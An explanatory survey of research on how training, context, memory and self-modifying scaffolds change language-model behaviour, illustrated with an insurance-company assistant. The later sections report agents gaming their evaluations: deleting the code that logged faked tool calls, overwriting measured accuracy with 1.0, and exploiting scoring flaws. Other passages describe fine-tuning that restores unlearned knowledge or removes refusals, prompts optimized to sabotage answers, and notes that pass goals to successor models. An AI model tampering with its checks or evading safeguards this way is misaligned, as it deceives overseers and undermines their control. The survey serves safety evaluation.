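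The share of parameters that can change has to fall in a middle range. If it is too small, the model learns nothing, and if it is too large, the model learns any behavior, whether or not it was already hidden there. The right range varies with the behavior. Kane and colleagues planted five behaviors in smaller models, and for most of them the planted model differed most clearly from its control when 3% to 10% of the parameters could change. For leaving tasks half done, the range was 10% to 50%. They haven't yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit, but their results show that an update too small to teach a behavior can reveal one that is already there.

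### Knowledge that returns after removal

Developers sometimes try to delete dangerous or private knowledge from a finished model, a process called unlearning. If it works, the model should respond to further training like one that never had the knowledge.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested this with facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Knowing the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so any recovery had to come from information still in the weights. They measured

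recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after retraining) / (original model's accuracy after retraining)

For facts learned in pre-training, the rate was at least 88% with every tested method that left the model's other abilities largely intact. Most of the knowledge was still in the model but had become harder to reach.

The researchers also invented names and birth years, which no model could have seen before. After the same retraining, a model that had never trained on them scored only 31.2% on the held-out birthdays, close to the 25% expected from guessing, which shows that the retraining didn't teach the missing facts. When a model learned the birthdays through fine-tuning and then unlearned them, two of the three unlearning methods kept recovery below 35%. Knowledge from a brief fine-tuning run may be easier to remove than knowledge from pre-training, so tests that use only invented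 facts can make unlearning look more effective than it is.

Training can restore unlearned knowledge without containing any of it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget the names of ten fictional authors. They then fine-tuned it either on other facts about the same authors or on questions about different authors' names, worded like the forgotten questions. The similarly worded questions brought back the forgotten names more strongly with all three unlearning methods. In one case, these questions restored names after a few updates, while the facts about the same authors restored none. Even "Lorem ipsum"-style filler text revived some forgotten Harry Potter trivia. Yoon and colleagues reduced the problem by rewording the material in many ways before unlearning it. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on biology also brought back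 unlearned knowledge about computer security.

For the insurance company, this means a harmless weekly update could undo a deletion. If the company made its assistant forget a former customer's details, new training conversations in the same question-and-answer format might restore them. The company should repeat its deletion tests after every update. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning weakened their unlearning too, but they could often restore the effect by applying the same stored change to the weights again, which takes little computation.

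A fact that returns after fine-tuning doesn't always prove that unlearning failed. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studied models of knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between items. Even a model retrained without the deleted facts recovered some of them after fine-tuning, presumably because the remaining links helped it infer them. A fair test therefore compares the unlearned model with a control that has received the same fine-tuning.

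Refusals can be similarly fragile. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of studies in which fine-tuning, sometimes on harmless data, weakened a model's safeguards. A model's refusal is therefore no evidence that it lacks the ability to fulfill the request.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If small updates mostly bring out capabilities a model already has, an evaluator could predict their effects by studying the model before training. Researchers disagree about whether this is also true of reinforcement learning, which AI companies use heavily to improve reasoning.

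Reinforcement learning has only the model's own attempts to work with, so if every attempt at a problem fails, there is nothing to reinforce. When a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a success only 0.8% of the time. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards become especially rare when a subject or style of reasoning is new to the model.

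*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reviews an earlier study, Limit-of-RLVR, which compared models before and after standard training. Pass@1 often rose, while pass@k for large k stayed the same or fell, as in the example with ten problems. This suggests that training mainly makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

But the argument assumes that the model's chance of solving a hard problem doesn't change during training. Practice on easier problems might raise that chance from one in a million to one in a thousand, and training could then reinforce the occasional successes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* similarly concludes that a suitable sequence of training problems can push a model beyond its original range. Longer training may have a similar effect. In 2025,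 Nvidia researchers on the ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks, and reported that it solved some problems on which the starting model failed in every attempt they sampled.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, so strictly speaking it could produce any solution. A solution can therefore be "new" only in the sense that the original model wouldn't find it within some stated number of attempts. The 2026 paper on curricula uses this standard, which makes the two positions compatible, because ordinary training mostly sharpens existing abilities, while training with extra structure or more time can add to them.

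For an evaluator's practical purposes, a system that improves from one success in a million attempts to one in two has gained a new ability. The dispute over whether such an ability is really new matters more for forecasting. If a planned update is a short run of standard reinforcement learning, sampling the current model thousands of times should reveal most of what the update could make reliable. This forecast becomes less reliable as the training gets longer and more carefully staged.

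### What a model never learned

The elicitation experiments suggest testing the opposite case. If small updates are powerful because of what is already in the model, they should be weak when the model never had the relevant knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models with the same architecture from scratch. One learned from ordinary text. For others, the researchers first removed documents about biology that could have dangerous uses from the training text.

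The stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which took out about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pre-training. A gentler version passed some flagged documents to a small language model, which selected the ones to keep. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the models trained on filtered data did as well on tests of other knowledge as the model trained on unfiltered data.

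O'Brien and colleagues measured the missing knowledge with questions from WMDP-Bio, a public test about biology relevant to weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Some runs used LoRA, and others allowed all 6.9 billion weights to change. The filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps. The researchers report that several hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo earlier defenses added after pre-training.

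Researchers compared models trained on filtered data with an unfiltered model that had received circuit breaking, a treatment that scrambles a model's activations on a chosen topic. In ordinary tests, the two defenses worked about equally well. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles with no particular connection to the topic quickly weakened the circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

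This is the clearest evidence that what a model already contains matters more than the form of the update. The two models had the same architecture and fine-tuning, and they showed equally little knowledge beforehand, but only the filtered model still showed little afterward. A rule that permits only parameter updates treats the two models identically, as does a cap on the number of training steps, although the same cap would be much safer for the filtered model.

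The resistance has limits. The pre-training text came to 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as much as the researchers used in their attacks, and each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. A determined group could use far more data and computing time. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Filtering can make relearning slower and more expensive, but not impossible, because the architecture can still store the missing facts.

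Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering a whole field of science or engineering out of the training data can leave a durable gap, but filtering out material related to simple tendencies, such as toxic language, doesn't. They also cite a study in which filtering had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss model. Lying to a customer or flattering one takes no specialist knowledge, so it would be hard to filter out everything a model could learn these behaviors from. The filtered biology models could still use the missing facts when a passage in the prompt supplied them. Adding circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

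### Testing before declaring a limit

Suppose the insurance company wants to assure a regulator that its assistant can't write software that breaks into other computers. A low score on a security test wouldn't be enough. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes between prompting a model that doesn't refuse and fine-tuning it on the dangerous task itself. If the assistant will keep training, the company needs to test it with fine-tuning. It should use an isolated copy and correct demonstrations written by the best experts it can find. If those experts can't do the task well, the company should add reinforcement learning and treat a negative result as weaker evidence.

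The test should use at least as much training as the system will receive. If the company plans 52 weekly updates of 2,000 examples each, a trial with 2,000 examples covers only the first week. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates and kept the best result, which is sensible because one badly chosen setting can make a model look incapable. To help show whether the training brought out an existing ability or taught a new one, testers could score the substance of answers separately from their format and train a control model in the same way. An existing ability is the more urgent problem because a much smaller update might also bring it out.

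The company should also report how often the trained copy succeeds over many attempts. An attacker with a program that checks whether an attack has worked can keep trying after thousands of failures, so a success rate of 0.1% per attempt (pass@1) may still be dangerous. If the real assistant will have a search tool, the fine-tuned copy needs one during the test, because the biology models were weakest against fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

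A developer who releases a model's weights has to assume that others will train it more than the developer would. Other people can fine-tune the model however they like, and the developer can't recall the copies. Casper and colleagues therefore argue for testing open-weight models after deliberate tampering as well as in their released form.

Evaluators should report the result with its conditions, for example, "no working attack in 1,000 attempts per task after training on 100,000 expert examples, with web search". They should also give it an expiry date, because a better scaffold or training method may bring out an ability that last year's couldn't, even starting from the same weights.

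## Accounting for change that needs no weight update

Even if a company freezes its assistant's weights at release to avoid the risks of further training, the assistant's behavior could change from week to week, because a language model's output depends on its context as well as its weights. If f(θ, c, x) is the model's answer to question x with weights θ and context c, then changing c can change the answer to x even when θ is fixed.

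In-context learning is a change in a model's behavior caused by its context while its weights stay fixed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a fixed network behaving like an adaptive learner, with only its hidden states (the activations inside the network) changing as it processes the prompt.

### How fixed weights can learn from examples

Suppose a context contains two worked examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and the question is 3. A fixed procedure could multiply each example's input by its answer, add up the products, and multiply the total by the new input and by 0.2:

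0.2 × 3 × (1×2 + 2×4) = 6

If the examples are 1 → 3 and 2 → 6 instead, the same procedure gives 0.2 × 3 × (1×3 + 2×6) = 9. It now triples the new input instead of doubling it, although its one stored number, 0.2, has not changed.

Transformers can do this with attention, the part of each layer that combines information from different tokens. Attention scores each earlier token by comparing it with the current one, then adds up information from the earlier tokens in proportion to their scores. The weights determine how to make the comparison, but the scores also depend on the text. In the case above, a simplified attention layer would score each example by multiplying its input by the new input.

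This procedure gives the same answer as one step of gradient descent. Suppose a model predicts w·x, starting with w = 0, and its loss is half the sum of the squared errors on the first two examples. The gradient is −(1×2 + 2×4) = −10, so one step with a learning rate of 0.2 moves w to 2. With other inputs, one step at that rate might fall short or overshoot. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) work through a general version of this construction in *Learning without training*, adapting it from von Oswald and colleagues.

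A hand-built example proves only that suitable weights exist. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) reviews experiments in which trained transformers learned to fit new sets of number pairs from the context. One of those studies concluded that a trained 12-layer transformer worked more like Newton's method than like gradient descent, which is slower. How large language models learn from ordinary text in their context is still largely unknown.

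### Reading a context as a change to the weights

Dherin and colleagues also prove a more general result, which applies to any context, whether or not it contains examples. In a transformer block, an attention layer passes its output to a small network that begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. For a given token, let a be the attention output without the context, a′ the output with it, and δ = a′ − a the difference. The block without the context would give exactly the same output as the block with it if W became W + ΔW, where

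ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is its squared length, which must not be zero. The formula works because aᵀa = ‖a‖², so ΔW·a = Wδ, and therefore (W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ = Wa′.

For example, suppose W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the context changes the attention output from a = (1, 1) to a′ = (3, 1).

- Without the context, Wa = (3, 4). With it, Wa′ = (5, 10).
- The difference is δ = (2, 0), so Wδ = (2, 6), and ‖a‖² = 2.
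- ΔW therefore has the rows (1, 1) and (3, 3), and W + ΔW has the rows (2, 3) and (6, 4).
- Multiplying this new matrix by the original a gives (5, 10), the same result as reading the context.

The second row of ΔW is three times the first, so ΔW has rank 1, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter. For complete transformers, the theorem also requires changing a list of constants in each block. Dherin and colleagues checked the theorem on a 10-layer transformer trained on number pairs, and the outputs agreed to about one part in a million. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a similar result for blocks like those in Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models.

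The computer never calculates ΔW or changes W, so there is nothing to restore when the context goes away. The formula also holds for a network with random weights, which learns nothing useful from its context, so it can't by itself explain why trained models learn well. Dherin and colleagues provide some experimental evidence on that point from the number-pair tasks, where the implicit changes reduced the error much as fine-tuning on the same examples did, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory but leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

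The change also differs from token to token. If another token had a = (1, −1), the ΔW above would have no effect on it, because (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. The context might still shift that token's attention output, which would require a different ΔW. In general, no single weight update reproduces a context's effect exactly. However, Dherin and colleagues could approximate that effect in a single-layer transformer by fitting a fixed update to as many as 100 questions.

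Even if a company allows no change to the stored weights, a new context can have the effect of a low-rank update in every block, with a different update for each token. An auditor who compares weight files will therefore miss this kind of change.

### One transformer that can run any program

A transformer that can write an unlimited number of steps can run any program, but the earlier proofs allow a different set of weights for each program. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove that one set is enough. A single transformer of finite size can calculate any function a computer can, given a finite prompt that depends on the function but not on the input.

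For the proof, Qiu and colleagues designed a simple machine with two endless tapes of zeros and ones. Its instructions can move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a particular digit, or halt. The prompt contains a program for this machine, written in an alphabet of 23 tokens. As in the earlier proofs, the transformer carries out the instructions one at a time and tracks the tapes through its own written record. A program that takes t steps on a standard Turing machine needs at most about t·log t written steps.

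If weights are software for a fixed interpreter, as Irie and colleagues suggest, this construction adds another level, in which the weights are the interpreter and the prompt is the software. Freezing the weights then doesn't limit which functions the system can compute.

The theorem's model differs greatly from those used in practice. Qiu and colleagues chose its weights by hand instead of training them. Its attention layers use only the best-matching tokens, while real ones spread attention over many. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and unlimited room for text, and it uses special procedures to encode the input and extract the answer. It doesn't show that any commercial model has such weights, and real models can lose track during long procedures.

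Later results relax some of these assumptions but give weaker guarantees. According to *DeepThink* (2026), researchers have constructed fixed transformers with ordinary attention that approximately carry out any algorithm from a finite library, where the prompt selects the algorithm. The library, accuracy and maximum program length must be set in advance. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) shows how a fixed transformer can imitate other neural networks whose weights appear in its prompt. Imitating a network requires at most as many prompt tokens as the sum of the ranks of its weight matrices, so networks with low-rank weights need only short prompts.

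These theorems rule out the general argument that a system with fixed weights must have a narrow range of behavior, though they don't prove that a particular assistant can do anything dangerous. Anyone who claims that a real assistant's range is narrow needs evidence about its weights, or enforced limits on what it can read and write.

### The same data in context and in training

Experiments on how much real models learn from context have had mixed results. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) found that performance kept improving beyond 2,000 examples in the context, and sometimes exceeded that of models fine-tuned on thousands of examples from the same dataset. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that three examples in context matched fine-tuning on 5,000, but that performance dropped sharply beyond about 900 examples in context, while fine-tuning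 kept improving with more data.

A model can also learn different things from the same text depending on whether the text is in its context or its training data. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this with facts about fictional celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey Through Time". Gemini 1.5 Flash had to match a description to one of four names, which reversed the order in which the facts had appeared. With the whole dataset in its context, it answered almost perfectly. After fine-tuning on the same facts, it scored near zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it chose names that had followed a description during training.

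The gap was smaller on other tests, and better training data could close it. The researchers asked a model to rephrase the facts, reverse them and draw inferences from them in context, then added the results to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then did about as well as in-context learning on the celebrity test, and in many cases better on a larger set of invented facts.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that earlier comparisons reached mixed conclusions partly because they were unfair. Some gave the two methods different numbers of examples or used models of different sizes, and others stopped fine-tuning after a single pass through the data. Ghosh and colleagues gave both methods the same strings from artificial languages with exact grammars, then checked whether each of 18 models assigned higher probability to new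 grammatical strings than to ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning usually did better on the language in the examples, but the methods did equally well on other languages. In-context learning also varied much more between models and depended on which tokens made up the language.

The insurance company can't rely on a test of one method to judge the other. If the assistant can't combine two clauses after being trained on a new policy manual, it might still combine them when the manual is in its context.

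### Improving a prompt automatically

A program can also search for a better context, much as training searches for better weights. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a simple prompt and tries it on a few tasks. A language model then reads the record of these attempts, including any error messages, and rewrites the prompt to address the mistakes. If the new prompt does better on those tasks, it joins a pool of candidates. The method mostly builds on prompts that are the best so far on at least one task, so the search doesn't narrow too early to a single approach.

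GEPA, which changes a model's prompts but not its weights, raised the average score of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on six benchmarks from 45.2 to 54.9. Reinforcement learning, which changed the weights, reached only 48.9, even though it used 24,000 attempts per benchmark and GEPA used about 3,900 on average. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, GEPA raised accuracy from 42.3% to 62.3%, while reinforcement learning reached 43.3%. Reinforcement learning did better on competition mathematics, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%.

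A longer comparison, *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), gives weight updates a larger role. Its lead authors include Lakshya Agrawal, the first author of GEPA. The paper states that changing the prompt alone typically can't match the gains from changing the weights. Alternating between the two worked better than either alone. On a fact-checking task, the paper estimates that accuracy would level off at 25.0% with the combined method and 17.3% with reinforcement learning alone.

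The combined method also reached the same scores with up to 70% less KL divergence from the original model. That helps preserve the model's other abilities, but it also means a developer could stay within a limit on weight changes by moving part of the change into the prompt. A cap on KL divergence should therefore apply to the divergence between the complete systems, each with the context it will use.

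Prompt optimization doesn't always help, and the optimized prompts may not carry over to another model. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) found that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on 250 math problems from 85.2% to 90.8%, while the gain from a hand-written prompt wasn't statistically significant. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts optimized for Qwen3-8B also improved GPT-4.1 Mini's average score, by 9 points. But *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that optimized prompts didn't reliably transfer and sometimes did worse on a new model than hand-written ones.

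A prompt optimizer can exploit flaws in the scoring, as reinforcement learning can. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) calls this prompt hacking and reports a rate of 86% for an existing optimizer, TextGrad, and 37% for its own method.

People may be able to read an optimized prompt without being able to predict its effect. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal and had it search for extra text that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt mentioned that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open, and it contained nothing a reviewer would recognize as a harmful instruction. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model ended most of its replies with the placeholder for the final answer instead of an actual answer.

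### Misalignment from eight examples

Narrow fine-tuning can make a model misaligned on unrelated questions, and examples in the context can do the same without training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, credit the finding about examples in the context to Afonin and colleagues, who explain it as a conflict between safety and following the context. Afonin and colleagues found that instructions to prioritize the context strengthened the effect.

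Earlier experiments of this kind presented harmful answers as a series of prompts and responses, then left a space for the assistant's next response. This format exposes the model to harmful text and also encourages it to continue the pattern. To separate these two influences, Liu and colleagues showed Gemini 3.1 Pro the same eight harmful answers, word for word, either as demonstrations written as the assistant's replies to users or as documents excerpted for the model to consult.

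The researchers then asked 64 questions, using ten sets of eight answers for each of two topics. The rate of misaligned answers was 30.0 percentage points higher with demonstrations of risky financial advice than with documents. For advice on extreme sports, the difference was 31.6 points. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The gap was nearly as large on the 35 questions unrelated to money, physical danger or similar subjects. For example, the model that had seen demonstrations advised a user who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off their social support.

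The harmful answers were identical, so exposure to them can't explain the difference. The two formats differ in several ways, and Liu and colleagues ran further experiments to find out which mattered. Prompt-and-response formatting had no effect when a label described the exchanges as bad examples or as cases involving other people. In another experiment, the team presented harmful or safe text as documents, with or without an instruction to continue its style and way of making decisions. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to questions outside the original topics.

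| Text in the context | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful financial advice | 0.0% | 54.3% |
| Harmful sports advice | 1.4% | 54.3% |
| Safe advice of similar length | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Neither the harmful text nor the instruction was enough by itself. This fits ordinary instruction following, since a model told to imitate reckless advice should become reckless. It is still a safety problem if a few answers about investments also change the advice a lonely customer receives.

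The source of the harmful text mattered in some models. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time after seeing harmful financial advice in its own past replies, but less than 2% of the time when the advice came from a tool. When Liu and colleagues told Gemini to continue the pattern, however, misalignment rose by about 45 points whether the harmful text appeared as the assistant's past replies or as tool output.

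GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap between demonstrations and documents. Several smaller open-weight models showed no consistent gap either, even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent. In Gemini, the gap for financial advice was largest with two to eight examples and shrank in longer contexts as the model refused more often. So a company can't assume that its model is vulnerable, or that the longest context is the most dangerous.

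Human reviewers confirmed the main difference and found slightly more misalignment than the automated judge did. Liu and colleagues also tested a defense, a system message telling Gemini to treat the supplied text as untrusted evidence. It reduced misaligned answers from 40–56% to 0 of 105 in each of four tests. They didn't test attacks optimized to defeat it.

For the insurance company, old customer conversations could be riskier to use as examples of how to reply than as records to look up. Labeling them as records should help, but it won't make bad information harmless. When Liu and colleagues had Gemini retrieve a mix of safe and harmful documents and treat them as evidence, it still gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of finance questions and 2.6% of sports questions.

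### Deleting a context and keeping a memory

*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) points out that a context is easier to read and edit than weights and doesn't overwrite the abilities stored in them. If the company removes a harmful demonstration from the context before the next conversation, the model starts that conversation with its original weights.

Deletion works this cleanly only if nothing else has saved the context's effects. A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, and *From Storage to Experience* (2026) explains that this is why developers add memory to agents. An agent might save a customer's preferences, or keep a list of lessons from earlier tasks and edit it after each new one. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) describes the second kind of system with two equations. With P for the stored list, Δ for the edits and θ for the weights, they are

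Pₜ₊₁ = Apply(Pₜ, Δₜ) and θₜ₊₁ = θₜ

The second equation keeps the weights fixed, but the first lets changes accumulate from one task to the next, as they do in training.

Even accurate memories can affect behavior where they don't apply. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored preferences such as impatience or concern about cost, then gave agents tasks to which those preferences were irrelevant. The preferences still affected the settings the agents chose when using tools. Across all eight models, the rate of worsened settings was between 0.38 and 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. In the insurance company's case, a note that a customer likes quick answers might lead the assistant to search too few records when it checks a claim. Instructions in the prompt and filters for irrelevant memories didn't fully solve the problem.

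Memory can also deteriorate when a model keeps rewriting it. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that an agent scored 43.2% when it repeatedly condensed its experience into lessons, but 76.6% when it kept the raw records. Each rewrite started from the previous version, so small mistakes accumulated. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) warns of goal drift, in which biases accumulated in memory can move an agent away from its original instructions. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a misaligned model could use stored notes to pass its goals on to a more capable successor.

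Replacing a model may therefore not fix a problem if the new model uses the old one's memory. Deleting one bad note may not be enough either, because the agent may already have copied its content into a summary or acted on it. The insurance company should save dated copies of the memory alongside the model's checkpoints and record which notes contributed to each summary. Before release, the company should test the assistant with the memory it will use, since a test with an empty memory covers a different system. If the company later fine-tunes the assistant on conversations that a bad note influenced, deleting the note won't undo the resulting changes to the weights.

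## Comparing weight updates with changes to code and structure

Memory is only one part of an agent's scaffold, and some agents now rewrite the rest of it, including their own program code. People who trust the parameter-only rule usually think of this freedom as the dangerous alternative. In most experiments so far, the language model stays frozen while the agent changes the code around it, so the evidence is much more about the scaffold than about the network's layers.

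### Agents that rewrite their own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that edits its own Python code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impractical, so this system tests each rewrite instead. It starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, an agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. If the copy can still edit code, it joins an archive, and any agent in the archive can be modified to produce later agents.

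After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which has programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human engineer might have made the same changes, such as having the agent edit part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, or attempt a task several times and pick the best solution.

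The new code also worked with other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the rewritten agent solved 59.5%. A company therefore keeps both good and bad changes to the scaffold when it replaces its model.

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine followed a fixed procedure to look for improvements. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents edit that procedure too. Their agents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot, performing about as well as the earlier system. They also learned to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers, scoring 0.71, compared with 0.63 for an agent people had designed for the task.

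The agents also became better at improving agents. The researchers tested this on an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds, the original improvement procedure typically didn't raise the score at all, while procedures that had evolved on other tasks raised it from 0 to about 0.62. Part of that gain came from learning the required answer format, but the original procedure didn't achieve even that. As they evolved, the agents had given themselves a log of past scores and a lasting memory of lessons.

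*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists several similar systems, including Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task.

Rewriting code can unintentionally change an agent's behavior. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested how often agents exploited flaws in the scoring of programming tasks. The starting agent did so in 55% of 38 cases, and two of its descendants did so in 39% and 32%, although the selection process had never measured this. The paper can't identify which rewrites caused the drop. Narrow fine-tuning also causes unintended changes in behavior, but usually for the worse.

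### Agents that tamper with their scores

An agent that can edit code can also interfere with how people measure it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop a model from inventing the results of tools it had never run. Their software added markers to the record whenever a tool ran, so markers in the model's own text meant it had faked a tool call. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the code that logged the markers, which left the detector nothing to find. It did this even though the researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents. They found that such cheating was more frequent when the code was visible.

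Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, searched the published records of five systems for similar edits. In one example they give, two lines in a large, mostly harmless rewrite replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 before saving the result. They count an edit as tampering if it breaks an obligation such as recording results accurately, whatever the agent's intent.

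Their auditor, the language model GPT-5.6 Luna, flagged at least one such edit in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rewrites and 73.6% of the hyperagents'. The rate was 18.3% for AFlow, a system that searches for better sequences of steps. In the first two systems, some edits from the first ten rounds remained in the final agent after 80 to 100 rounds.

These percentages are uncertain because the auditor makes mistakes. In a test with planted edits, it found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. At that rate, a rewrite with ten harmless edits would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm. But the planted harmless edits closely resembled tampering, so ordinary edits probably cause fewer false alarms. The low rate for AFlow also suggests that the auditor doesn't flag everything.

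A system that changes only its weights can learn to cheat too, as Jose and Stastny's models did within 24 training steps. But those models could only exploit flaws already in the scoring, while an agent with write access to the scoring code can create new ones.

### Safety losses by route

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested four ways agents change themselves: through their weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows).

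| Route | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Models trained on tasks they had generated themselves | Safety scores fell for every model |
| Memory | A coding agent saved lessons from earlier tasks | Refusals of harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Tools | Agents built tools and reused them on riskier tasks | 65.5% of cases were unsafe on average |
| Workflow | A program optimized the steps of a coding agent | Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

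The table doesn't support a ranking of the routes, because the memory and workflow experiments used the same harmful requests but different models, and the tool experiment had no "before" score. But it is evidence against the idea that an agent stays safe as long as only its weights change, since safety declined even though the self-generated training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In a related experiment, an agent that operates a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing sites after it trained itself.

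One difference between the routes supports the usual intuition. Shao and colleagues tested a model every 10 steps during 200 steps of self-training and found that its safety declined gradually. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent with a growing memory seemed stable for 50 rounds and then abruptly became unsafe. It had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Regular tests are more likely to catch a gradual decline before it becomes serious. But this comparison rests on one experiment per route, and a fragile model of the kind Bakman and colleagues built can change just as abruptly after a single training step.

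The workflow result shows how a code change that would not alarm even a careful reviewer can make an agent less safe. The optimized workflow had the model write three independent solutions and then combined them or picked the best. If the model refuses a harmful request 36.3% of the time on each independent attempt, it refuses on all three only 0.363³, or 4.8%, of the time, which is close to the measured 5.6%. The selection step also tended to pick more detailed answers, which made the harmful ones worse.

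Simple fixes helped on each route but never restored the original level of safety. Extra safety training raised the self-trained model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety instruction to the workflow raised the refusal rate there from 5.6% to 13.1%.

The routes also overlap. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a stored memory can become a constraint on a plan, an input to a tool or a rule in a workflow. A developer who forbids changes to the workflow but lets the system store memories may therefore find that the workflow changes anyway.

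### A model that edits its own weights

A model can modify itself without changing its scaffold. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, to improve itself. The model received its graded answers to practice math problems and a Python session in which it could read and replace its weights. The session blocked gradients, so the model couldn't train. It had to work out each change and then test it by answering the same problems with the old and new weights.

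The initial diagnosis showed that many answers ran out of space before reaching a conclusion. In one case, the model repeated a single sentence 549 times. In its most successful session, it added 0.5 to one type of parameter in every linear-attention layer. This parameter helps set how quickly a layer's running memory fades. The change raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, mainly because the model finished more of its answers.

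A more elaborate edit came from a different session. The model compared its internal activations for answers that finished with those for answers that didn't, and found the direction u that separated the two averages. It then replaced two weight matrices in one early layer with

W' = W − 0.05uuᵀW

which removes 5% of whatever the layer writes along u. If the layer's output had a component of 10 in that direction, it would now have 9.5. The edit changed the two matrices by only 0.6% and 0.1% of their size, and accuracy rose by 1.1 points.

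Smaller models in the same family failed. The 2-billion-parameter version made no edit. The 4-billion version added random noise to its weights, scored zero in its own tests and withdrew the changes. The 9-billion version submitted its edit anyway, and its accuracy on new problems fell from 47.5% to zero. Even the largest model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions that included a final check on reserved problems. Each session started from the original weights, so the experiment doesn't show that such gains can accumulate.

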